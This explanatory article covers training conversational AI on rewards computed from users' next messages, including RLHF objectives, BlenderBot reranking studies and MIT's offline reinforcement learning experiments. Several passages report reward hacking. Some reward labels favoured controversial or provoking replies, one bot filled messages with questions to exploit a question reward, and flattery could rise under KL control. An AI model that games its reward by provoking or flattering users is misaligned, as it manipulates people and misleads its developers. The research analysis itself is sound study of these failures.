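# Rewards computed from the user's next message in training conversational AI

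## What a reward from the user's next message is

What a user does after a chatbot replies often shows whether the reply was good. People say thanks, complain, rephrase their request, or close the window. A *next-message reward* is a number that developers compute from this reaction and use to train the chatbot to give more replies that people respond well to and fewer that they respond badly to. Developers first did this with social chatbots in the late 2010s and now also do it with general assistants and coding agents.

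*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an assistant to answer with YES or NO and asks whether water is wet. The assistant answers in a full sentence that water is wet. The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The user never rated the reply, but anyone who reads that message knows that the reply failed, and roughly why.

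### Getting a number out of a message

Training requires a numerical reward, and developers can compute one from the user's next message in several ways. The crudest is to check whether the user wrote back, on the theory that people abandon bad conversations. Developers can also count the words in the message, since people who have lost interest write less, or run a classifier that labels it positive, neutral or negative. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried all of these on logs from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot.

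Other signals depend on what the message does in the conversation. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort follow-up messages by whether they repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error (with or without a correction), ask for clarification, or express thanks or praise. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add dismissals and skimming in *UXBench*. They flag a reply as skimmed when the next message arrives within 30 seconds and too soon for the user to have properly read a reply of that length.

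These rules can disagree badly about the same conversation. Suppose the assistant had simply answered "YES", and the user, satisfied, had written nothing more. Scoring 1 for good and 0 for bad, simple versions of the rules would give:

| Rule | Full sentence, then "I said YES or NO only." | "YES", then silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the user writes back | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the user writes at least five words | 1 | 0 |
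| 1 if the message is positive in tone | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the user says thanks | 0 | 0 |
| 1 unless the user repeats or rephrases the request | 0 | 1 |
| 1 unless the user complains | 0 | 1 |

The rules about writing back and about length rank the two replies in the wrong order, because a user who got what they asked for has no reason to go on. (A twenty-word threshold would give both replies 0.) The tone and thanks rules don't distinguish between the replies. Only the rules for repeats and complaints rank them correctly, and they do so by assuming that silence means success, though people also go silent when they have given up.

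*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user copying a reply. It writes the observed signal as Y = Y\* · T, where Y\* is 1 if the user liked the reply and T is 1 if the user was inclined to act on it. Under this formula, a copy proves that the user liked the reply, but a missing copy is only weak evidence that they didn't. How weak depends on the kind of conversation, because people copy good answers to factual questions but hardly ever copy anything from a casual chat. The same goes for thanks, since many satisfied people never say it.

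### Policies, reward models and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a conversation, and the chatbot sends one sampled from that distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a *policy* and write it as π(y | x), the probability of reply y given conversation x. Training assigns rewards to replies and adjusts the policy to make high-reward replies more probable.

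The standard source of rewards is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example replies for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. People cannot rank every reply that a model generates during training, so the team trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. It gives each reply to a prompt one number, and the difference between two replies' numbers represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. The team then trained the original model to score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for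 drifting too far from where it started.

During that last stage, the policy gets a prompt, writes one reply and receives a score, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which one pull has no effect on the next. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states more generally that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a *contextual bandit* if actions have no effect on the next state. In a contextual bandit, the agent observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. Researchers were already treating machine translation with user feedback as a bandit problem before today's language models existed.

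### Three objectives

Let x be the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, y the reply, and o the user's next message, which may be silence. Let g(o) be the score a developer's chosen rule gives o. Let D be the collection of conversations that training draws its contexts from, and let U(o | x, y) be the probability that the user responds with o after x and y. Nobody can write down a formula for U, because it describes how real people behave.

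*Bandit RLHF* maximizes the score R(x, y) that annotators outside the conversation would give:

$$J_{\text{bandit}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

A *next-message reward* replaces the annotators' score with the score of whatever the user writes next:

$$J_{\text{next}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;o\sim U(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[g(o)\big]$$

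*Multi-turn optimization* lets the conversation run on and adds up the scores of all the later messages. A discount γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant messages count for less:

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{\,t-1}g(o_t)\Big]$$

In this sum, the context x at turn t+1 is the previous context plus the reply and the message that followed it. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem in nearly this form, and allows the reward at each turn to depend on the conversation and the reply as well as the next message.

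The formulas for bandit RLHF and for a next-message reward are more similar than they look. Averaging g(o) over everything the user might write after x and y gives a function of x and y alone, which can replace R(x, y), so the same training software works with either. In bandit RLHF an annotator judges the reply, whereas a next-message reward depends on what the user does next. A reply can therefore raise its score only by changing how the user responds. A correct answer can do that, but so can a question added at the end, which invites a response whatever the quality of the text before it.

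A next-message reward also leaves out anything good or bad that a reply leads to later in the conversation. Suppose a pleased message scores 1, an annotated complaint scores −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A student asks for the solution to a homework problem. If the assistant gives the solution, the student says thanks and leaves. If it asks which step is causing trouble, the student grumbles, then works through the problem with the assistant and sends three pleased messages in a row. With a next-message reward, giving the solution scores 1 and asking the question scores −1. Under multi-turn optimization, giving the solution still scores 1, but asking the question scores −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.44. An annotator might prefer either reply. Whether a reward that looks only one user message ahead is as safe as annotators' ratings of single replies is an open question that can't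 be answered from the formulas alone.

Training counts as multi-turn optimization when each reply's label includes the scores of later turns, however many replies are scored. Training on a next-message reward therefore doesn't qualify, even though developers usually apply the reward to every reply in long conversations. Jiang and colleagues' method does qualify. They collect complete conversations, label each reply with the discounted sum of all later scores, and train a reward model to predict that sum. Then they run ordinary single-turn RLHF against that reward model. They prove that, if the predictions are accurate, any policy that improves on the predicted sum at every turn is also at least as good over whole conversations. If the label were the next message's score alone, the same procedure would no longer be multi-turn optimization.

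The terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses "next-turn rewards" to mean a reward model's scores for the assistant's own reply to a logged conversation. No user responds to that reply, so in the terms above this is bandit RLHF.

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that bears on whether the user's next message carries information about the reply just before it. They trained customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated user and operate tools such as a booking database. Such agents are usually rewarded only at the end, when a program checks whether the task succeeded, so every step gets the same credit, including mistakes and repairs. Zhao and colleagues kept that reward and added a smaller one for each stretch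 of the agent's work between two user messages. The added reward was +1 if the user then confirmed something, closed the conversation or supplied what the agent had asked for, −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged the proposal or changed their mind, and 0 if the response was vague. It depended only on the message right after that stretch. The average success rate over nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion.

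The more telling result came from a control that shifted the reactions by one stretch of work, so that each reward went to the wrong stretch. The gain over the end-of-task reward then disappeared. But this was a single training run, and the simulated user gave the trainer a private label for its own behaviour with every message, which real users don't do. The gains also came mostly from telecom support tasks.

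### Scoring replies that no user has seen

A next-message reward is defined by what users would write after replies from the policy now in training, but a log contains what they wrote after replies from whichever chatbot was running at the time. The log is *on-policy data* if that chatbot and the policy are the same version, which is often not the case. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for instance, trained small open models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and they acknowledge that this biases their objective relative to the on-policy one.

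Developers who run their own product can get on-policy data by deploying the current version for days or weeks, logging the conversations, retraining, and deploying again. Jiang and colleagues call this "batch online" and describe it as the common pattern in production.

Even then, a log holds only one reply per context, so it doesn't show what the user would have written if the assistant had said just "YES". Developers use the message o to compute a label g(o), then train a reward model to predict the label from x and y alone. The model can then score replies that no user has read, but its predictions can be trusted only for replies that resemble the logged ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that if a chatbot says nearly the same thing every time, a reward model can learn little about alternatives from its logs. They suggest deliberately varying tone, length and emoji use while collecting data.

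Developers can use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. They have the chatbot generate several candidate replies and send the one that the reward model scores highest, a method known as *sample-and-rerank*. Pang and colleagues used 20 candidates per message. The method requires extra computation for every message sent.

### Why developers want the signal

Annotators have to be paid, so the budget limits how many labels they can produce. Users write their next message anyway, and the main expense is the computing time needed to turn it into a score. In *OpenClaw-RL*, for example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate each user response several times as +1, −1 or 0 and keep the majority vote.

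The feedback also comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and might misread what the customer wanted. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotators rank replies to isolated prompts, while a user responds in the middle of a task, with a history and a purpose that an annotator never sees.

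Rewards from the user's next message can also cover more turns than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which most chat products have but users rarely press. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers used the buttons on 0.6% of turns. Any message after the first in a conversation can receive a sentiment score, and these messages make up about 83% of user turns. Most scores were neutral, but about 8% of turns carried a positive or negative signal, more than 13 times the share with a button press.

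Hong and colleagues found a wider gap in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, where users pressed the dislike button 65 times but repeated 10,337 requests and rephrased 4,773. They plausibly attribute this to incentives, since pressing a button does almost nothing for the user's task, while repeating a request may produce a better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues make a similar point about praise, which helps the user less than a correction does and is far less common.

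### Feedback, metrics and training signals

*Explicit feedback* is a deliberate judgement, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a heart. *Implicit feedback* is evidence of a reply's quality that developers infer from ordinary behaviour, such as complaining, rephrasing a request or leaving. The user who wrote "I said YES or NO only" wanted a shorter answer and wasn't trying to rate the reply. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places, so numbers from different studies need to be compared with care. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call heart reactions on Meta's chatbot implicit, although the user has to press and hold a message to leave one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call remarks such as "that's wrong" in the middle of a chat explicit, because the text refers openly to the reply. Some implicit feedback, such as copying a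 reply, involves no message and so is not a next-message reward.

Developers can use a number computed from the user's next message as a metric or as a training signal. Nam and colleagues used sentiment as a metric. They scored existing conversations and compared the scores with other signs of satisfaction, but did not train a model on them. When developers train on the same number, the policy changes in whatever way raises it.

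Han and colleagues did both with one reward model, which predicts whether a reply will receive a heart. When they used it as a metric, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten versions of the chatbot. But the developers had not directly optimized any of those versions for hearts, so the result is much weaker evidence that the score is accurate for models trained to raise it than for models that were not. Even for deciding which versions to release, Han and colleagues advise using the score only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

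## BlenderBot: scoring replies by how users answered

Three years before Meta put BlenderBot 3 online, researchers at Stanford and Facebook (now Meta) built a chatbot that scored its own replies by how people answered them. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) called it a "self-feeding chatbot" in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* because it collected new training examples from its own conversations.

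### The self-feeding chatbot

The bot picked each reply from about 128,000 lines that crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) had written in short get-to-know-you chats with each other. After every exchange, a classifier estimated the person's satisfaction from 0 to 1, based on the bot's last reply and the person's answer.

To train the classifier, the researchers had crowdworkers chat with the bot and rate each reply from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the groups apart. They evaluated the classifier by its F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a classifier finds most of the unhappy answers and raises few false alarms. Trained on a thousand examples, the classifier scored 0.84. A handful of hand-written patterns for phrases like "what are you talking about?" scored 0.42. People complain in many other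 ways, so the patterns caught only about a quarter of the complaints.

The bot's next step depended on the estimate:

- Above 0.5, it stored the person's message as an example of a good thing to say at that point, and carried on. Small talk is symmetrical, so a good line for the person is usually a good line for the bot.
- Below 0.5, it wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer, paired with the conversation as it stood before the bad reply. The bot later trained on predicting these answers, alongside its main task of picking the next line.

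In one logged chat, a crowdworker asked whether the bot preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic, and the bot answered that it was going to the doctor about its knees. The worker objected. The bot asked what it could have said, and the worker said it could have chosen the beach or the woods.

In Hancock and colleagues' test, the bot had to pick the line a human had written from 20 candidates. A bot that started with 20,000 examples of human conversation got 30.3% right. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 answers to the "Oops!" question raised that to 39.7%. For a bot that started with all 131,000 human examples, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 answers helped about as much as adding 60,000 imitated messages, which is surprising because nearly half of the answers were instructions or suggestions that would make no sense as lines in a chat.

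The self-feeding chatbot was a forerunner of next-message rewards but did not use one itself. Its satisfaction score decided which human sentences it would learn from, and never made the bot's own replies more or less likely. Hancock and colleagues also tried something closer to a next-message reward by training the bot on its own replies whenever the person seemed satisfied, but accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%. Some of that drop comes from the test, which scores the bot on picking what a human wrote.

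The researchers also had trouble identifying excellent replies, a problem that doesn't depend on the test. They trained a classifier to do this on more than 34,000 examples, but even when it only had to find a tenth of the excellent replies, at most 70% of its picks were right. Unhappy users say a few recognisable things, such as "that doesn't make sense", whereas an excellent reply is mostly followed by an ordinary message.

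The "deployment" in the title was a simulation with crowdworkers as the users. They were told to talk as they would to someone they had just met. Members of the public behaved differently.

### The BlenderBot 3 data

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. It had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and kept a memory of earlier conversations. Users could agree to share their chats for research. With the paper *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) released more than 353,000 of these conversations, containing 6.2 million messages, and 155,000 cases in which a user had marked a reply as good or bad with a button.

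Many of these users were trying to provoke bad replies from the bot. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call fairly arbitrary. By this measure, just over a quarter of the conversations they analysed were adversarial. Crowdworkers who read samples judged 75% of users' messages to be good in ordinary conversations, but only 45% in adversarial ones. For the bot's messages, the figures were 85% and 77%.

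This made imitating users a much worse idea than it had been in 2019. When Xu and colleagues added all the users' messages to the training data of a smaller BlenderBot, the share of its replies that their reward model rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. They had not filtered the messages by satisfaction, as Hancock and colleagues did, but the filter may not have helped much, since someone who enjoys baiting a chatbot may look satisfied.

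BlenderBot 3x, Meta's successor to BlenderBot 3, learned mainly from explicit feedback. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the button presses and on crowdworkers' ratings, used it to label the logged replies, and trained the chatbot to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The button presses were fairly noisy. Crowdworkers thought that 53% of the replies users had flagged as nonsensical were good.

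### Pang and colleagues' labels

Pang and colleagues took the same logs, ignored the buttons, and asked whether the users' next messages would do instead. Their data ran from August 2022 to January 2023 and held 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users. Every label was 1 or 0, and depended only on the message that came right after the bot's reply:

| Label | The reply scores 1 if the user's next message... |
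|---|---|
| Replied | exists |
| Length | has at least *k* words (they tried *k* = 20 and *k* = 5) |
| Non-negative sentiment with length | is positive or neutral in tone, and has at least 5 words |
| Positive sentiment with length | is positive in tone, and has at least 5 words |
| Joy with length | expresses joy, and has at least 5 words |

Pang and colleagues used existing classifiers to label tone and emotion. One, trained on tweets, sorted text as positive, neutral or negative, and the other chose among joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and neutral. The researchers added the five-word minimum partly because these classifiers did badly on very short messages. They call all the labels "coarse" proxies and note that a long message might be a tirade against the bot.

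Pang and colleagues then trained a reward model for each label by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, as a classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1. They tested each classifier on equal numbers of good and bad replies, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were right 76% of the time for the 20-word label, 68% for the replied label, 67% for joy with length, and 60% for non-negative sentiment with length.

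Some labels were even harder to predict, and Pang and colleagues dropped them. They tried scoring a reply by how many messages the user sent afterward, and by the total number of words in those messages. No threshold they tried raised accuracy above 60%, even when they excluded short conversations. A label for whether the next message showed anger or disgust reached about 55%.

The failure of the two longer-range labels is interesting, because they are the ones closest to multi-turn optimization. Counting the user's later messages is the same as giving each of them a score of 1 and adding up the scores without a discount. A single reply probably has little influence on how long someone stays, and the classifier could see nothing of what came afterwards. (The companion app Chai did train on labels for conversation length.)

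Finally, Pang and colleagues used each classifier to rerank sets of 20 candidate replies sampled from a BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters. The logs came from the much larger BlenderBot 3, so they were not on-policy data.

### What the labels selected

Crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the model's ordinary reply to the same conversation, looking for the one that was more sensible, engaging and friendly. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. A label's lead is the percentage of comparisons that its replies won minus the percentage that they lost. Separately, GPT-3.5 Turbo read 200 replies for each label and answered questions such as whether the reply contained anything controversial. The main results were:

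| Selection rule | Lead over ordinary replies (points) | Seeks information (%) | Off-topic (%) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reply) | – | 32.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 | 43.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Replied | −1.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Length, *k* = 20 | +12.0 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Length, *k* = 5 | +5.0 | 56.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
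| Non-negative sentiment with length | +8.5 | 60.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Positive sentiment with length | +6.5 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Joy with length | +9.5 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

The 20-word label did best with the crowdworkers. Its replies won 43% of comparisons, lost 31% and tied the rest. The label combining joy with length came next and also halved the share of controversial replies. The replied label did not improve quality and produced the highest share of controversial replies.

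These leads are less certain than they look. Pang and colleagues first collected 100 comparisons for each label, then another 100 only for the 20-word, sentiment and joy labels, which were doing well. This favours labels that got lucky in the first batch. They report the 20-word and joy leads as significant at the 5% level, but a rough calculation from the published counts puts the joy lead only about 1.7 standard errors above zero, which is significant at that level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. The replied label's −1 comes from only 100 comparisons, so a true lead or deficit of 10 points would not be surprising.

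Some of the gain also comes from choosing among 20 replies, whatever the rule. Picking the most probable candidate, which uses no information about users, gave a lead of 3 points. When crowdworkers compared replies chosen using the labels with replies chosen using that rule, the lead of the 20-word label shrank to 7.5 points and the lead of joy with length shrank to 4.

Nearly all the rules led to more replies that sought information, mostly by asking questions. The rise was largest for non-negative sentiment with length, from 32.5% for ordinary replies to 60%. But choosing the most probable reply already raised the share to 43%, so the labels explain only part of the increase. For three of the labels, the share of replies that were off-topic and sought information rose from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues suggest that slightly irrelevant questions may have helped keep users engaged.

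### Whether provocation earns an answer

Pang and colleagues suggest that the model may have given controversial replies because the replied label favours messages that "provoke the user into responding one more time". Unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5% with either the replied label or the 20-word label, and they suggest this is possibly because users who feel attacked find it hard not to answer back.

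This is a natural reading because the replied label gives the same score whether the user answers "what a lovely idea" or "how dare you". If insults get answers more reliably than compliments do, a classifier trained on this label should prefer insults. The two sentiment labels and the joy label, which don't reward every answer, all led to fewer controversial and unfriendly replies than the baseline. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of label matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged about 49 of 200 replies controversial for the replied label and 17 of 200 for joy with length, a gap too large to put down to chance.

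The evidence that the replied label made things *worse* than the ordinary chatbot is weaker. That comparison is 49 against 34, a little under two standard errors, and the difference in unfriendly replies (25 against 18) could easily be chance. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged these behaviours. It agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time on behaviour, but only 64.5% of the time on which of two replies was better, which is why they paid crowdworkers for that job. Its mistakes on behaviour would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create a false one, unless they were more common in one set of replies.

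A bigger problem is that the provocation theory predicts a wider effect than the study found. People angry enough to answer back often do so at length, so the 20-word label should also have increased the share of controversial replies. That share stayed at 17%, the same as the baseline, and the 5-word label raised it by only two points. Most of the evidence for the theory therefore comes from a single label.

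The replied label was also positive for most bot messages. Conversations averaged about 23 messages, roughly 12 of them from the bot, so only about one bot message in twelve could go unanswered. The classifier gave the chatbot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957, and reranking raised it to 0.999, so the choice among 20 candidates depended on very small differences. With the 20-word label, by contrast, reranking raised the average score from 0.332 to 0.708. The small differences may partly explain why the replied label did not improve quality, and they leave more room for accidental patterns in the logs to determine which reply is chosen.

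One such pattern could come from trolls. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, adversarial conversations, in which users baited the bot, ran slightly longer than ordinary ones (25 messages against 22), and the bot's replies in them were inappropriate about four times as often. A classifier could learn from this that controversial replies go with continued conversation, even if the replies didn't keep anyone talking. Its input included the earlier messages, so it might have allowed for the type of user, but Pang and colleagues didn't test whether it did. Training the same classifier without the adversarial conversations would have helped to show whether the pattern came from the trolls or from the effect of the replies.

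Nobody tested the theory on users, either, because Pang and colleagues never put the reranked chatbot online. They know which replies the classifier predicted people would answer, but not whether people would have answered them. Redeployment might have corrected some of the problems. They point out that if a chatbot started to ask too many questions, the next round of users would react to that, and developers could retrain on their reactions. Redeployment might also have made things worse, if provoking users really did get them to reply.

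Reranking is also a weak form of optimization. A reply the model would write once in a thousand tries will rarely be among the 20 candidates, so reranking by the replied label could only select from replies the small model was already fairly likely to give. About one in six of its ordinary replies counted as controversial before any reranking. Reinforcement learning could optimize much more strongly by making rare replies common. Pang and colleagues leave that for future work and warn that it might need safeguards against reward hacking, given how imperfect their classifiers are.

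In the study's data, rewarding an answer of any kind didn't produce better replies, and it favoured more controversial replies than rewarding a happy answer did. Provocation is a reasonable but untested explanation for the second result.

The numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The chatbot went off-topic in more than a tenth of its ordinary replies, which current assistants rarely do, and a stronger model would probably have subtler ways of getting users to respond than starting an argument. Later developers have also moved from scoring the tone of the user's message towards scoring what the user says about the reply.

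### The cost of rewarding joy

Joy with length looks like the safest choice in the table, but Pang and colleagues worried that fewer controversial replies could also mean fewer conversations about serious things, such as anger at an injustice or an ordinary bad day. They didn't measure this.

The way the label works gives some reason for the worry. Someone who has just told the chatbot about a death in the family is unlikely to answer with joy, so even a kind and sensible reply will probably score 0. A reply that cheerfully changes the subject has a better chance of scoring 1. Crowdworkers comparing the two would probably prefer the kind one.

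## MIT's dialogue experiments: sentiment and laughter over whole conversations

Pang and colleagues scored each BlenderBot reply by the single message that followed it. A few years earlier, a group at the MIT Media Lab had tried to train chatbots on users' reactions over the rest of the conversation. Its first paper on this, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), used 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Jaques, Shen and colleagues used 45,179 pairs in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). They trained more than 40 small chatbots on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, let people talk to them online, and used the logs to train new bots.

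Learning from a fixed set of logs, with no chance to try out new replies, is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Jaques and colleagues chose it for safety, because they wanted to test a bot before releasing it to the public. They cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which picked up offensive language from its users in less than a day. The method is also practical, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), because a bot that learns by talking to people mostly talks nonsense at first, which is very tedious for them.

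### The rewards

Jaques and colleagues wrote 30 candidate rewards and checked which were higher for replies that users had upvoted than for replies they had downvoted. Eight passed and went into the training mix with the weights below. The last three rows are candidates that were left out.

| Reward | How it is calculated | Text it depends on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | A model trained on tweets predicts which of 64 emojis fit the text. Happy ones add to the score and unhappy ones subtract | User's next message | 0.10 |
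| User laughter | Number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" | User's next message | 0.10 |
| Word similarity | Word overlap | Bot's reply and the user's message before it | 0.15 |
| Meaning similarity | Closeness of the two texts in a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers | Bot's reply and the user's message before it | 0.15 |
| Bot question | 0.5 for a question word, plus 0.5 for a question mark | Bot's reply | 0.10 |
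| Bot sentiment | As for user sentiment | Bot's reply | 0.10 |
| Repetition within a reply | Minus the number of repeated words | Bot's reply | 0.15 |
| Repetition within a conversation | Minus the number of repeated words | The conversation | 0.15 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer | User's next message | – |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the happiest moment came after the unhappiest | Whole conversation | – |
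| Conversation length | γ^(N−n) · N for reply n in a conversation of length N | Whole conversation | – |

Only the rewards for user sentiment and laughter depend on how the user reacted to the reply, and together they make up a fifth of the total weight. The other rewards mostly reflect how the researchers thought a good chatbot should talk.

The formula for conversation length gives most of the credit for a long conversation to the replies just before the user left. If γ is 0.5 and a conversation runs to ten turns, the ninth turn gets a reward of 5 and the first gets about 0.02.

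User sentiment and laughter are each computed from a single message. The training method extends the horizon by adding the rewards of later exchanges to each reply's own, with a discount of 0.5. If the discount applies once per exchange, the next reaction counts fully and each later one counts half as much as the one before, so the first two reactions carry three-quarters of the total weight. In Jaques and colleagues' equations, though, a step is a single word. Taken literally, the equations give a reward that arrives ten words later about a thousandth of its full weight. Either way, the bots were trained on something much closer to a next-message reward than "over whole conversations" suggests.

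### Why a fixed log misleads the learner

The bots wrote one word at a time. Jaques and colleagues started from *Q-learning*, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect if the bot adds word a to the conversation so far, s. Training pushes each estimate toward the reward just received plus the best estimate available at the next step:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

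With a fixed log, this goes wrong as follows:

1. The vocabulary has 20,000 words. At each point, the log shows what happened after one of them, and the network has to guess the value of the rest.
2. Some guesses are too high. The maximum picks out the highest guess, which is likely to belong to a word that the network has overrated. If all 20,000 words were really worth 0 and the guesses had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess would be about 4.
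3. That inflated number becomes part of the target for the previous word, whose own inflated estimate feeds into the word before it.
4. A bot in live conversation would try the overrated word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate. A bot that learns only from logs never finds out.

Researchers call this *extrapolation error*, and it gets worse as the horizon gets longer. Under the toy assumptions in step 2, with fresh errors at every step, the average estimate settles at 4γ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount. The true value is 0, but the estimate is 4 for a discount of 0.5 and 36 for a discount of 0.9.

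Jaques and colleagues' plain Q-learning bot produced lines such as "where did you say to me?" and filled every message to the maximum length with questions. They attribute the nonsense to extrapolation error and note that the endless questions exploited the reward for asking questions. This reward hacking could happen even with perfectly accurate value estimates, because question marks did raise the reward.

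### Penalizing distance from a language model

Their remedy was *KL control*. It uses a second model, p, the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and makes the policy π pay for departing from it:

$$L(\pi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(\tau)\big]}{c}-D_{KL}\big[\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big]$$

Here τ is the sequence of words, r(τ) is its total reward, and c sets how much the reward counts against the penalty (they used c = 2). The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Word by word, the policy now collects

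$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c}+\log p(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The middle term penalizes the policy for choosing improbable words. The last term rewards it for spreading probability over more words, which matters because dialogue models tend to repeat a few stock replies.

For a single choice of word, the best policy under this objective multiplies each word's probability under the language model by e^(r/c), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the network overrates a nonsensical word by 4 points, as in the example above. Plain Q-learning would choose it every time. With KL control and c = 2, the word's probability rises by a factor of about 7, for example from one in a million to about seven in a million.

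The KL penalty keeps the bot speaking English, but it does much less to limit fluent replies such as flattery. If the language model would open with a compliment 2% of the time, and compliments earn 4 points more reward than anything else, the same factor raises the share to about 13%.

Jaques and colleagues added two smaller safeguards. They ran the network five times with random parts switched off and used the lowest estimate, which penalizes words whose value estimates are uncertain. In some versions they also replaced the maximum with a softer average over all words.

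### What people thought of the bots

Eighty crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings, about 40 per bot. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35.

KL control clearly beat the other offline methods. The two KL-control bots scored 12.18 and 11.30, against 8.70 for plain Q-learning and 10.17 for an established method restricted to words that are likely under the language model. But the language model they all started from scored 16.03 without any reinforcement learning. When Jaques and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better starting model, the KL-control bots scored 14.67 and 13.98, the other offline methods scored at most 11.91, and the starting model scored 18.59.

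They also trained bots on one reward at a time. The total ratings below have margins of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points.

| Training reward | First starting model | Better starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.03 | 18.59 |
| Low repetition | 15.48 | – |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 14.53 | 13.00 |
| User sentiment | 14.40 | 15.40 |
| User laughter | 14.28 | 12.98 |
| Bot question | 14.05 | 14.71 |
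| Words elicited | – | 13.70 |
| Conversation length | – | 13.57 |
| All eight rewards together | 11.30 | 14.67 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals work better than manual votes, mainly because users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The evidence is weak. With the first starting model, votes and user sentiment scored about the same. With the better one, user sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than votes, about two standard errors, and it was the best of the eight rewards they tried. The best reward with the first model was low repetition, which doesn't depend on the user's reaction.

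None of the rewards improved on leaving the model alone. Yet with the first starting model, the KL-control bots did get what they were trained to get. Users wrote happier messages to them and laughed more than they did with the starting model. On the paper's combined measure of these reactions, the starting model scored −0.04 and the KL-control bots 0.10 and 0.25, in standard deviations from the average. So people responded more warmly to bots that they then rated as worse. (With the better starting model, the reactions hardly differed.)

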